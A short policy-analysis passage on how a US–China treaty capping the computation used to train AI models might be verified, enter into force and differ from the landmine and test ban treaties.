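If the United States or China refused a compute cap, other countries could not get around the refusal by signing a treaty without the major powers, as they did with landmines. A ban on autonomous weapons might still restrain many armies without those powers, but a compute cap that excluded either country would not cover one of the main developers of frontier AI. However, if the two agreed on a cap between themselves, they could change it as the technology advanced without needing approval from 126 other governments.

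Verification would probably come up sooner in talks on capping the computation used to train AI models. A cap would impose a specific and burdensome limit, so each government would want proof that the other was obeying it, even though inspectors can count chips in a data centre more easily than they can tell whether a drone needs permission to fire. Neither government could easily argue, as Russia did in Geneva, that existing law already deals with the problem, because no international law limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model.

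The treaty could enter into force as soon as the United States and China ratified it, and other countries could join as their developers approached the cap. If the two instead required ratification by every country with large data centres, any one of those countries could block the treaty from entering into force, as any of 44 countries could under the test ban treaty.
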